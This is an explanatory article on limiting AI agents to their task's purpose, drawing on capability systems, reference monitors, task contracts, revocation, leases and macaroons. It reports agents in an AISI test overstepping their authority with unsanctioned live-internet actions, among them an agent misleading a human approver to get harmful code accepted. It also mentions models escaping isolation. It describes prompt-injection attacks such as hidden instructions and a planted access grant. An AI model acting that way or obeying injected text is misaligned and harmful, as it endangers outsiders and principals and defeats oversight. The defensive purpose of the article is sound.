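# Enforcing the purpose of AI agents through capability revocation and information-flow tracking

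## Why permission to act does not settle what an agent may do

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses software tools to carry out a task for a person or organisation, called its principal. The task usually requires access to things outside the model, such as files, a mailbox, a payment account or the internet, and the principal grants that access for a purpose. Computers mostly check only whether the account the agent runs under may perform an operation. An agent can therefore take out-of-scope actions, which its permissions allow but its purpose does not. The methods for preventing them come largely from two older lines of work in computer security: capability systems, which control who holds which right and how the right ends, and information-flow tracking, which follows data from its source to the actions it affects.

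The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, describes a relevant case in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. In 10 of the runs, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by misleading the person who had to approve it. That person refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and was used in 43 of the 122 runs. The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they were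 not 19 independent failures.

No agent broke out of the sandbox that isolated it from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools and so the test would resemble what a human attacker can do. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable by the intended route, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not yet know how far the agents treated the live internet as part of a fictional scenario.

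The case is therefore weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but it illustrates the gap between access and authority well. The agents could reach the open internet, but they were authorized only to carry out an exercise on a simulated network. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure and contrasts it with containment failures, such as the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models defeated their isolation controls and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A stronger sandbox helps against containment failures, but it would not have stopped traffic over a connection that AISI had opened itself. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation work only after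 it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs the tests.

### The agent loop and the tool call

A language model only produces text, so developers surround it with an ordinary program, often called the harness, that turns the text into action. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model, acting as the planner, responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and fills in its arguments. A call to send mail, for example, includes the recipient, subject and body. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it.

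*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a division of roles in which the model proposes an action, the harness mediates it and the environment changes. An email the model proposes is only a string of characters until the harness runs the function that sends it. The commit point is the last moment at which someone can still withhold the effect, so any control meant to prevent an action has to operate before then. Zhu and Cai also argue that competence and authority vary independently. A weak model can hold broad credentials, and better reasoning does not change what the tools permit.

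### How agents leave their task

The best-studied cause is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The harness gives the model the principal's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, so anyone who can write to the page can add text that looks like a request. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who asks an agent to summarise several papers. One of the papers contains hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, to read private files and send them out.

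Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into forms meant for names or search terms. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's input. This works because a database language has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from data. English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

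Training makes models more resistant to injected instructions. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which faced an automated attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may do better, but Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone can never guarantee safety from such attacks. Whether an action is authorised depends on who deployed the agent and for what purpose, which the text the agent reads cannot establish. An attacker can copy any cue the model learns to trust, such as a marker for system messages, because the cue is also text. Their theorem shows only that an attack succeeds with a probability above zero, so a model could still fail very rarely. Even rare failures may be too many for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages and has access to a payment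 account. Researchers commonly measure defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections planted in the material the agent reads.

An agent can also go out of scope with no attacker involved. According to AISI, the agents in its incident were trying to complete a hard exercise and kept searching for ways to do it, some of which involved real people. An agent can also go out of scope by mistake, as when it deletes the wrong one of two folders with similar names. A filter that looks for malicious instructions does not help much in these cases, because the agent is acting on its legitimate task.

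Authority can also remain in force after the reason for granting it has ended. Suppose a principal lets an agent read a mailbox to find one invoice, and the agent keeps that permission through its next ten jobs. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about a technical version of this problem in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that a system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check must update that result whenever authority changes.

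An ordinary permission check cannot distinguish any of these calls from a proper one. The account has the required permission and the arguments are well formed, so the service carries out the request.

### Access lists and the confused deputy

Most operating systems and online services decide who may do what with access control lists. Each object, such as a file, has a list of the identities that may use it. When a program asks to open the file, the system checks whether the list includes the identity under which the program runs. This gives the program ambient authority, meaning that it has rights merely by running under some identity, and those rights apply to every request it makes, whatever prompted the request.

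Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what went wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in a system directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler the right to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed it, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

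The compiler used its own right to access that file to carry out a request from a user who had no such right. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to state which it was using at a given moment. Checking the file name would not have worked, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory and it held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

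An agent with access to a mailbox is the same kind of deputy, since it runs with its principal's rights and reads text from strangers. If a planted sentence leads it to forward a contract to an outside address, the mail server checks only whether the principal's account may send mail, so it allows the message. The agent is more exposed than the compiler at Tymshare, because any sentence it reads can affect any call it makes afterwards, while the compiler's damaging input came only through a file name.

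### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it in a stated way. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file but no general right over the directory. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The user had no capability for the billing file to pass, and the file's name alone would not have let the compiler write to it.

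The idea was two decades old by then. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for the core of an operating system. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of the subject, explains the design in detail. Each running process had a list of capabilities, each identifying an object and the permitted uses, such as reading, writing or executing. The process referred to a capability by its position in the list, and the system looked up the object and permitted uses. A process could start a subordinate process, whose list began empty. The parent could hand over part of its authority by copying capabilities into that list, but only ones it held itself, and could take that authority back later by deleting them.

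The same arrangement suits agents. A language model can write any string, including a convincing imitation of a password, so whether a reference grants access has to depend on a table that the model cannot edit. Bhushan recommends that a trusted broker keep the real credentials hidden from the model and apply them only after a policy check.

The word "capability" causes some confusion. In most writing about AI, a model's capabilities are what it can do. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, uses "capability" for a tag on a piece of data that records the data's source and permitted readers. Such a tag is closer to what security researchers call a label.

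Capabilities do not fully solve the confused deputy problem when the deputy is a language model. Hardy's compiler had fixed code that would always use the statistics capability for statistics. A language model, by contrast, decides at each step which capability to use, and injected text can lead it to pick the wrong one. The resulting harm depends on how many capabilities the model holds and how much each one allows.

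### Checking every action, and granting little

The limits on an agent need a component to enforce them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report for the US Air Force, described such a component, the reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what is authorised. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel assumed that some legitimate user would be malicious. That assumption also fits an agent that may be under someone else's influence.

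Anderson placed three requirements on the mechanism. It must be tamperproof, since a program that can alter the monitor can grant itself anything. It must always be invoked, since any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold. Anderson showed that the HIS 635, a commercial system of the day, fell short. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check when it worked on a program's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have made the monitor too large to analyse and test completely, because the operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

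Today's agents can fail in the same ways. A monitor that inspects calls to the mail tool is not always invoked if the agent can also send mail from a command line. The monitor can be in the harness, a separate proxy or the service itself, but every path to an effect has to go through it. A second language model that judges whether actions look acceptable may catch many that are not, but nobody can test it exhaustively. Bhattarai and Vu therefore want a deterministic program to decide whether to allow each action the model proposes before it is executed. They acknowledge that if the policy allows an agent to send mail, the monitor will let through a harmful message. AISI's monitoring in July had none of these properties, since it was general network surveillance that raised an alarm after the data had left.

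Under Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege, a policy should give every program and user only the privileges the job requires. The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege. If AISI's agents had needed the internet only for tools, access to a few download sites would have been enough. But AISI also wanted realism, and a narrow connection gives up some of it. The principle is also harder to apply to agents than it was to programs in 1975. An administrator can work out a compiler's privileges once because it has one job, but an agent's job changes with each request, and sometimes in the middle of one, so the privileges it needs change too.

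Capabilities limit what an agent can do, information-flow tracking limits what may influence its actions, and revocation, the withdrawal of a grant, limits how long its authority lasts. *Trident* (2026), a three-model architecture for agents, gives separate formal bounds on what the agent can ever execute and on how far untrusted content can steer its plan. Both bounds assume, among other things, that a monitor checks every action and that the tools' descriptions are accurate. Suppose an agent has to pay one invoice. A capability to pay up to £500 to an approved supplier keeps it from emptying the account, but text planted in an email could still lead it to choose the wrong supplier from the approved list. If the data is labelled with its origin, the monitor can refuse a payee that came from the email. The agent could still pay the right supplier again the next day, unless the grant ended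 with the first payment.

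## Writing the purpose as rules a program can check

A monitor can refuse a second payment only if someone has set a limit of one, and a principal's request seldom includes such limits. "Pay this month's three supplier invoices" doesn't specify a maximum amount, which account to pay from, or what to do if a fourth invoice arrives halfway through. Someone has to turn the request into a task contract, which restates the purpose as rules a program can check. These rules specify which resources the agent may use, what it may do with them, under what conditions and until when.

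The permissions that online services usually offer are too coarse to express the purpose of a specific request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer $100 from my account to Bob". OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act on a person's account at another service, authorises an operation such as making transfers, whatever the payee and amount. An agent asked to pay Bob $100 is therefore also authorised to pay other people other amounts.

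### From a request to a contract

Suppose a company records its invoices in an accounting system and keeps a register of approved suppliers with their bank details. The agent can read both but cannot edit either. A contract for the three invoices might look like this:

| Field | Rule for this task |
|---|---|
| Resource | The three invoices recorded as due in November, the supplier register and the company's current account |
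| Operation | Read the invoices and the register; make payments from the account |
| Argument limits | Bank details come from the register; the amount matches the recorded invoice and is at most £5,000 |
| Budget | One payment per invoice and £9,000 in total |
| Expiry | 6 pm today |
| Right to delegate | A subordinate agent may read the invoices but may not pay them |
| Conditions for more access | The principal approves the exact payment |
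| End of the task | The bank confirms the third payment, or the principal cancels |

Even this short request required some interpretation. Whoever wrote the contract had to decide whether "this month's" meant dated or due in November, and had to choose the £5,000 and £9,000 limits.

The resource and operation fields have to apply to what a call will do. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing task contracts, a tool's declaration links its arguments to its effects, so a rule about sending messages applies to the address in the call. A message to two recipients uses up two sends. The monitor rejects a call that lacks a recipient or includes an argument the declaration does not list.

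Limits on arguments matter most when an attacker wants the agent to misuse a tool it is allowed to call. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe an attack in which the agent calls the expected payment tool with the expected amount, but pays a different recipient. A list of allowed tools cannot stop this attack, so their system sets a rule for each argument. Some values must exactly match the request or a trusted record, others must come from a named field in the output of a named tool, and the agent may choose the rest freely. In the invoice contract, the bank details must come from the register, but the agent could write a note to the supplier in its own words.

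The source must be one an attacker cannot write to. In an example from *Trident*, a caterer's invoice arrives by email, and no trusted record contains the amount. If the policy took the amount from the email, anyone who could alter the email could set the payment, so the policy only caps the payment at $5,000. The caterer's bank account is in a trusted vendor record, and the policy accepts it only from there.

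A budget has to apply across calls, because payments that each stay under a cap can together far exceed it. *Agenra* keeps two counts, one against the user's permissions and one against a ceiling for the application, and each call has to fit within both.

Expiry and the end of the task are separate fields because a task can stop without succeeding. *Agent Contracts* (2026) lists several conditions that end a contract regardless of success, including an exhausted budget, a time limit, a cancellation and an unrecoverable error. If one of the three invoices were wrong, the agent would never make the third payment, and without an expiry time it would keep its access to the account.

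The right to delegate determines what authority an agent may pass on to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes limits on which actions and resources a subordinate agent receives, under what conditions and for how long, and on how many times agents may pass the authority on. *Bounded Agents* (2026) requires that no handover widen the authority. The subordinate may receive only resources and actions that its parent has, its budgets can be no larger than the parent's, and it inherits every prohibition. Two subordinates could still hold £9,000 each under that rule, so the agents' spending also needs to count towards a shared total.

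A task may also require an action that nobody foresaw. *Bounded Agents* handles this with a single-use approval tied to a digital fingerprint of the action, its target and its parameters, so an approval for one payment cannot be used for another. *Trident* also lets the user request an amendment, a new rule that lasts until the task ends. Neither an approval nor an amendment can go beyond the root policy, which an administrator writes before deployment and which applies to every task.

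### Rules that are too wide or too narrow

A first attempt at the payment rule might allow "up to three payments of at most £5,000 each to approved suppliers". This is too broad, because the agent could pay the same supplier three times. Requiring "one payment to each of three different suppliers" prevents that, but is too narrow if one supplier sent two of the invoices. Tying each payment to a recorded invoice solves both problems, but only because neither the agent nor the suppliers can edit the company's invoice records.

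Written instructions often leave this kind of question open, even when a professional drafted them. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) describe a security firm whose agent tests a client's websites. The brief allows the agent to send up to 10,000 read requests in total, of two kinds, to any subdomains of example.com. It leaves open whether the agent may test a subdomain that points to another company's servers, or follow a redirect to a different domain. Under the paper's contract, the agent may request the page that redirects it, but the monitor blocks the request to the new domain. AISI's exercise left a similar question open, because nobody had told the agents that outsiders were off limits.

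### Why an action does not reveal its purpose

One way to enforce a purpose is to name it and have the monitor check each action against it. Privacy researchers tried this long before AI agents, because privacy policies usually restrict why an organisation may use data as well as who may see it. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, by Byun and Li, gives each data item a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Both sets are drawn from a tree in which general purposes, such as marketing, branch into specific ones, such as marketing by email. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits everything below it and everything above it. For example, prohibiting marketing by email also prohibits marketing in general, because permission for marketing in general would include email.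 The database grants access only if the request's purpose is allowed and not prohibited.

The system still has to determine the purpose of each request. Byun and Li infer it from the user's role in the organisation and from attributes of the role and the system. This can work for a clerk in the billing department, but an agent that runs under its principal's account has the same role in every task. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) adds that most systems treat a purpose as a label with no meaning of its own. It proposes also checking whether the purpose for which someone accessed the data can be achieved. Such a check would stop an agent that cannot make payments from reading invoices "for payment".

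*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan that serves the purpose as well as possible, with no redundant steps. It models the situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of each action's outcomes and a reward for each action. The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) measures how far action *a* in state *s* advances the purpose. The best plan maximises the expected sum of γ^*i* × *r*(*s_i*, *a_i*) over all steps *i*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

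Their example is a hospital physician who takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to his own private practice for further analysis. Hospital rules allow this only for treatment, but he also profits from the referral. In the model, the X-ray is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise he has to send the record, and the practice's test then succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12. If the X-ray was enough, diagnosing straight away is worth γ × 12, while sending the record first delays the diagnosis by a step, which reduces its value to γ² × 12. Sending it was not part of the best plan for treatment, so he broke the rule. If the X-ray was not enough, sending the record was part of the best plan for treatment. A physician who cared only about the fee would have sent it too, so the log cannot show which motive he had.

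An auditor can therefore prove that someone broke a rule of the form "only for treatment" by showing that no optimal plan for treatment could have produced the logged actions. If such a plan exists, the audit is inconclusive, and Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance. For a rule of the form "not for profit", the same method can prove compliance but not a violation. Tschantz and colleagues also surveyed people on how they understand the word "purpose". The answers fitted the planning definition much better than an earlier one, in which an action is for a purpose if it improves how well the purpose is satisfied.

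The audit is hard to apply to an AI agent. It needs a model of everything the agent could have done and how well each action would have worked, and it assumes that the agent planned optimally. Language models often take unnecessary steps, so the audit would count harmless ones as violations. Inconclusive cases are also common. An agent might read the supplier register to pay an invoice, or because a planted sentence asked for a list of suppliers, and the two reads look the same. A task contract avoids the question of motive because, as David and colleagues put it, whether to admit an action depends on its effects and not on the agent's intent. The drawback is that the contract allows any action with permitted effects, even if a planted sentence prompted it.

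### Who writes the rules

A developer or administrator can write the rules before the agent runs. These rules can be reviewed and tested, but they have to cover tasks that nobody has requested yet. *Trident* gives the example of a company policy that lets the agent share files with colleagues and pay approved vendors up to $5,000. While the agent is working on a task to pay a caterer, the same policy would let it follow an injected instruction to send everyone in the company a list of attendees and their dietary needs.

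*Trident* narrows such a policy with templates, which are rules with a blank. The administrator might write "one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ, if θ comes from a vendor record". At the start of a task, a language model chooses the templates the request needs and writes a ceiling on what the task's rules may allow. The model can tighten a template but cannot write or widen one. A conventional program checks that everything the rules could allow falls within both the ceiling and the company policy. When the agent looks up the caterer, the monitor fills in θ, so the rule adapts to the task without anyone writing policy after the agent has read the email.

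A hazard analysis starts from the harm that the rules should prevent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. The analyst lists the people an agent affects, what each values and how they could lose it, then works out which behaviour could cause each loss. In the paper's example, an agent resolves calendar clashes. It moves a meeting because of the user's medical appointment and, with no attacker involved, tells a colleague by email what the treatment is for. The user values privacy and the colleague values prompt notice, so the analysis produces two requirements, which the analyst then turns into checkable rules. An email must not contain details that are private from its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee after it changes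 an event.

Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules by whether an action must be blocked, is required, is allowed without asking or needs the user's confirmation. A monitor that can only refuse calls cannot fully enforce a required action, because it cannot make the agent send the email. The researchers tested the approach on a formal model of the calendar agent, using software that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This shows that the rules prevent the hazards the analysts had identified, if the data labels are correct, but not that the analysts identified every hazard. Doshi and colleagues recommend the method for agents with a narrow job, since it is hard to say what a general-purpose agent must never do.

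A language model can also draft the rules from the request, and a person then approves them. *Permission isn't purpose*, by Sinha and Zaharia, describes how this works in Omnigent, Databricks' open-source system for running agents. The declared intent of a session is a short policy. Before each tool call, the system checks the policy and permits the call, denies it or asks a person. For an agent that works unattended, the owner fixes the intent in advance. In an interactive session, the user describes the purpose in ordinary language, the agent drafts the policy and the user approves it. The agent has no tool for removing or editing a policy, but it can propose an additional one for a person to approve. A permissive new policy cannot override an existing denial.

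Sinha and Zaharia demonstrate the system on an agent that checks the quality of a customer table and posts a summary. The agent can also give people access to tables, which it needs to do for other jobs. A note planted in the table contained instructions to grant access to an outside "auditor". The agent granted it when no intent was declared. When one was declared, the system blocked the grant but still let the agent post the summary after a person approved it. This is a single demonstration by the system's makers, and it is easy for this kind of policy because the task never required the tool that the attacker wanted to use. The invoice task does require the payment tool, so allowing or blocking each tool would not stop the agent from paying the wrong account. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that the intent limits which actions run, not what data passes through them. Omnigent is still in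 alpha, and Databricks supports only built-in policies on its own platform.

Having a model draft the rules saves work but makes them less predictable. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a system that extracts the action, resource, conditions and purpose from written policies and turns them into code. Even with automatic checks on the output, repeated runs on the same text can produce different rules, which might allow different things. The person who approves a contract therefore needs to see the rules the monitor will run.

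### Only the trusted request may widen authority

Only the principal's authenticated request and the rules set by the system's operator should create or widen an agent's authority under the contract. If text in an invoice could add a payee, any supplier could change the company's payment rules.

The agent can still use what it reads. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to log in to a website, which then emails a one-time code with an instruction to enter it. The agent needs this outside information to finish the job, but its authority to act on it comes from the user's request. In their system, a tool's output can supply a value where an existing rule calls for one, but it cannot create a new permission.

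The model that drafts the rules needs the same protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that it is circular for the model that receives the authority to also write the policy, because an attacker who manipulates its prompt could gain more authority through the authorisation process itself. Omnigent relies on a person to catch this. *Trident* and *ToolFence* instead draft the rules in a separate model call that receives the request and trusted tool descriptions, but no outside content.

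The two systems differ when a task needs something the contract left out. *ToolFence* sends the proposed action to another language model, which can approve it and add a rule. This spares the user a permission prompt, and Li and colleagues note that people accept the vast majority of these anyway. However, the proposal comes from an agent that has read untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to influence the reviewing model's input. On AgentDojo, *ToolFence* reduced successful attacks on the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of tasks completed when no attack was present fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attacks unfold over many innocent-looking steps, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence.

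*Trident* does not let a model approve such actions. If any input is untrusted, the user has to decide, and a model drafts a new rule only when the user asks for one. In tests with four models on 45 tasks that depend on outside content, it completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack. Some requests cannot become a useful contract. If a user tells an agent to "do what Jane's email says", no policy can always separate what the user wanted from what an attacker added to the email. The user has to narrow the request or approve the actions one by one.

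### The gap between the rule and the purpose

A translation is correct if the rules and the request agree on whether to allow each action in every situation the system could reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets out this standard and explains that nobody can check it directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. David and colleagues prove that their monitor lets through only actions that satisfy the contract, even if an attacker controls the model, but the proof does not cover mistakes in the contract itself. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare each final action with a trusted record of the user's intent, and acknowledge that a match does not show that the record is what the user meant.

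Suppose one of the three invoices is for goods that never arrived. The accounting system lists it, the supplier is on the register and the amount is within the limit, so the monitor allows the payment. The principal would have wanted to withhold it, but the contract has no rule about delivery. A better monitor would still allow the payment, because it would enforce the same contract. Someone who knows what the company expects in return for its money has to add the missing rule.

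## Granting authority for one subtask and ending it on time

The contract for the three invoices runs until 6 pm, but the agent doesn't need all the access it grants for that long. Once the agent has looked up the suppliers' bank details, for example, it has no further use for the supplier register. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named after temporary access that outlasts the reason for granting it. The remedy is to grant authority when a subtask needs it and withdraw it when the subtask ends. Withdrawing authority is harder than granting it, because programs can copy capabilities and pass them on.

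### Revoking access through an intermediary

Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, illustrates the problem using two programs, A and B, and an object X. A gives B a capability to read and write X, and later comes to trust B less. A can send B a read-only capability, but B still has the old one and may have given copies to other programs. To find every copy, the operating system would have to suspend all other activity and search every program's memory. The owner of X could instead change X's internal identifier, which would make all existing capabilities for X useless, but this would also cut off programs that A still trusts.

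In Redell's solution, A creates a small intermediary object, called a link, puts the capability for X inside it, and gives B a capability that leads only through the link. When B reads X, the operating system follows the link and uses the capability inside, without letting B copy it. B can freely copy its own capability, but every copy leads through the same link, so A can end all of this access by destroying the link. A can also weaken the capability inside to reduce what B may do. Neither change affects programs that reach X through other links.

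B can pass its access on by creating a second link that leads to the first. The recipient then has only the rights that every link in the chain allows, and either A or B can cut the chain at its own link. But the system has to follow the whole chain each time a program uses X. Redell thought this might make access far too slow, and proposed building revocation into the core of the operating system instead. The delay matters less for AI agents, because a few table lookups take very little time compared with a language model's response.

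A broker that hides the real credentials from an agent can work in the same way. The agent holds a reference, and an entry in the broker's table links that reference to the credentials. Deleting the entry ends the access, even if the agent has saved the reference in its notes or sent it to another agent.

### Leases

A lease expires on its own, unlike a link, which stays in place until someone cuts it. Access therefore ends even if the principal forgets to revoke it or the message to revoke it gets lost. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. They designed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A workstation might get a 10-second lease on a file, during which it can use its copy without checking with the server. Anyone who wants to change the file has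 to wait until the workstation agrees or the lease runs out, so a crashed workstation can delay the change only for the rest of the term.

Shorter leases reduce the delay after a failure but require more renewal messages. From measurements of file use on one system, Gray and Cheriton estimated that a 10-second lease would eliminate 90% of the traffic for keeping copies up to date, compared with checking at every read. Total server traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases would reduce it only slightly.

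The holder can't count on the full term, because the lease takes time to arrive and clocks differ. If the server grants *t* seconds, the holder can safely use

*t* − (*m* + 2*p*) − ε

seconds, or none if the result is negative. Here *m* is the time the message takes to travel, *p* is the time a computer needs to send or receive it, and ε is an allowance for the difference between the clocks. An agent's grant can avoid most of this problem if the service that carries out the action checks the expiry time against its own clock.

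A short grant limits how long a stolen or forgotten credential remains useful, but the length of a subtask is hard to predict. A ten-minute grant might expire in the middle of a difficult repair, or stay open for nine minutes after an easy one.

### Macaroons

An agent that gives part of its work to another agent often needs to share part of its access too. It could ask the service for a narrower credential each time, but that adds a delay and requires the service to support it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the service. Each restriction, called a caveat, is a condition that every request must meet, such as "the operation is read" or "the time is before 6 pm".

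The holder can add caveats but can't remove them. This works because of HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. The service keeps a root key *K* and creates a macaroon from a random identifier *n*:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*)

To add the caveat *c*₁, the holder uses the existing code as the key for the next one:

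*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

The holder then passes on *n*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀ private. The recipient can add a second caveat by using *s*₁ as a key. Removing the first caveat would require *s*₀, which the recipient can't recover from *s*₁. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with the final code and checks every caveat. Adding a later expiry time doesn't extend the recipient's access, because the earlier one still applies.

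In an example from the paper, an online forum has a macaroon that lets it read and write blocks 100 to 500 of a storage service until 8 May. For one of its users, the forum derives a second macaroon that covers only block 235, works only from a single network address and expires on 1 May. The storage service doesn't have to do anything until the user makes a request.

Macaroons take so little computation to create that they can expire within seconds. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as one that checks whether someone has revoked the grant. That service can end access before the expiry time by refusing the proof. Like a web cookie, however, a macaroon works for anyone who obtains it and can satisfy its caveats. The harness should therefore hide macaroons, like other credentials, from the model.

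### Passing part of the authority to a sub-agent

Attenuation means narrowing authority as it passes from one holder to the next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that asks a sub-agent to summarise something. The sub-agent shouldn't inherit the right to write files. With macaroons, the first agent can add caveats that name the task and the service, and limit the time and the number of uses. These caveats only help if the service that checks them can interpret them.

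Common ways of passing on access don't narrow it automatically. OAuth's token exchange can record which agent is acting for which, but *Bounded Agents* points out that it doesn't compute a smaller set of rights at each handover. A shared secret key doesn't narrow access either. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tests a design in which agents vouch for requests with a common HMAC key. A valid code proves only that someone with the key created it, so any agent with the key can vouch for more authority than the user granted. Macaroons avoid this because only the service has the root key.

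*AGENTCAP* (2026) has each agent sign the authority it passes on. To check a token, the verifier works back from the last agent to the original grant. At each step it checks the signature, confirms that the grant is no wider than the one it came from, and looks for a revocation. The verifier never reuses the results of earlier checks, so a revocation anywhere in the chain invalidates the token at the next check.

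Attenuation limits each sub-agent's authority but not their combined authority, so their spending still has to count towards a shared budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, find the same problem when an agent produces modified versions of itself and each version inherits the original's grant. Two versions might also keep different permissions. If one can read sensitive data and the other can send data outside, together they can do something that no single grant allowed.

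Zhu and Wang's protocol divides an agent's unspent budget between its successors and cuts off the original agent in the same step. Restoring an earlier version of the agent doesn't restore money it has already spent. Zhu and Wang prove that total spending stays within the original grant if, among other conditions, the records include every descendant and every protected action passes through the monitor. The tests replayed 32 prepared decisions. They show that the implementation follows the protocol, but they don't measure how it would perform with many agents.

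### Ending a grant when the subtask ends

PORTICO, Santos-Grueiro's reference monitor for coding agents, ends a grant when a trusted event shows that the subtask is over. The monitor describes each possible action by its tool, the privilege it needs, the resource, the effect, the intent and the current phase of the work. These descriptions fall into four sets, each contained in the one above it in this table:

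| Set | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Actions for which the agent has a tool | Reading a file outside the sandbox |
| Reachable | Available actions on resources that the sandbox lets the tool reach | Reading packaging notes that have nothing to do with the task |
| Admissible | Reachable actions that the contract allows, now or after a further grant | Editing a second source file that the task will need later |
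| Executable now | Admissible actions for which the agent currently has authority | Editing the first source file |

A sandbox controls the second set. A permission list fixed for the whole task must include everything the agent might need at any point, so it makes the whole third set executable from the start. PORTICO tries to limit the fourth set to what the current step requires.

The task contract states what the agent can use at the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant and what it may never do. When the agent requests access, the monitor looks for a rule that covers the request. If it finds one, it issues a grant but doesn't perform the action. The grant creates handles, which are references to specific resources and effects. The handles appear among the agent's options at the next step, and the agent makes a separate call with one to read or change the resource.

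Each handle is tied to an epoch, the period during which its grant is in force. The monitor records each handle's task, epoch, resource, privilege and effect in its own table and checks every call against that record. An action can go ahead only if no global prohibition applies, the work is in the right phase, and the action has either initial authority or an active grant. When a grant closes, its handles disappear from the agent's options and the monitor rejects any later attempt to use them. A file's name or an old handle may remain in the model's context, but neither gives it access.

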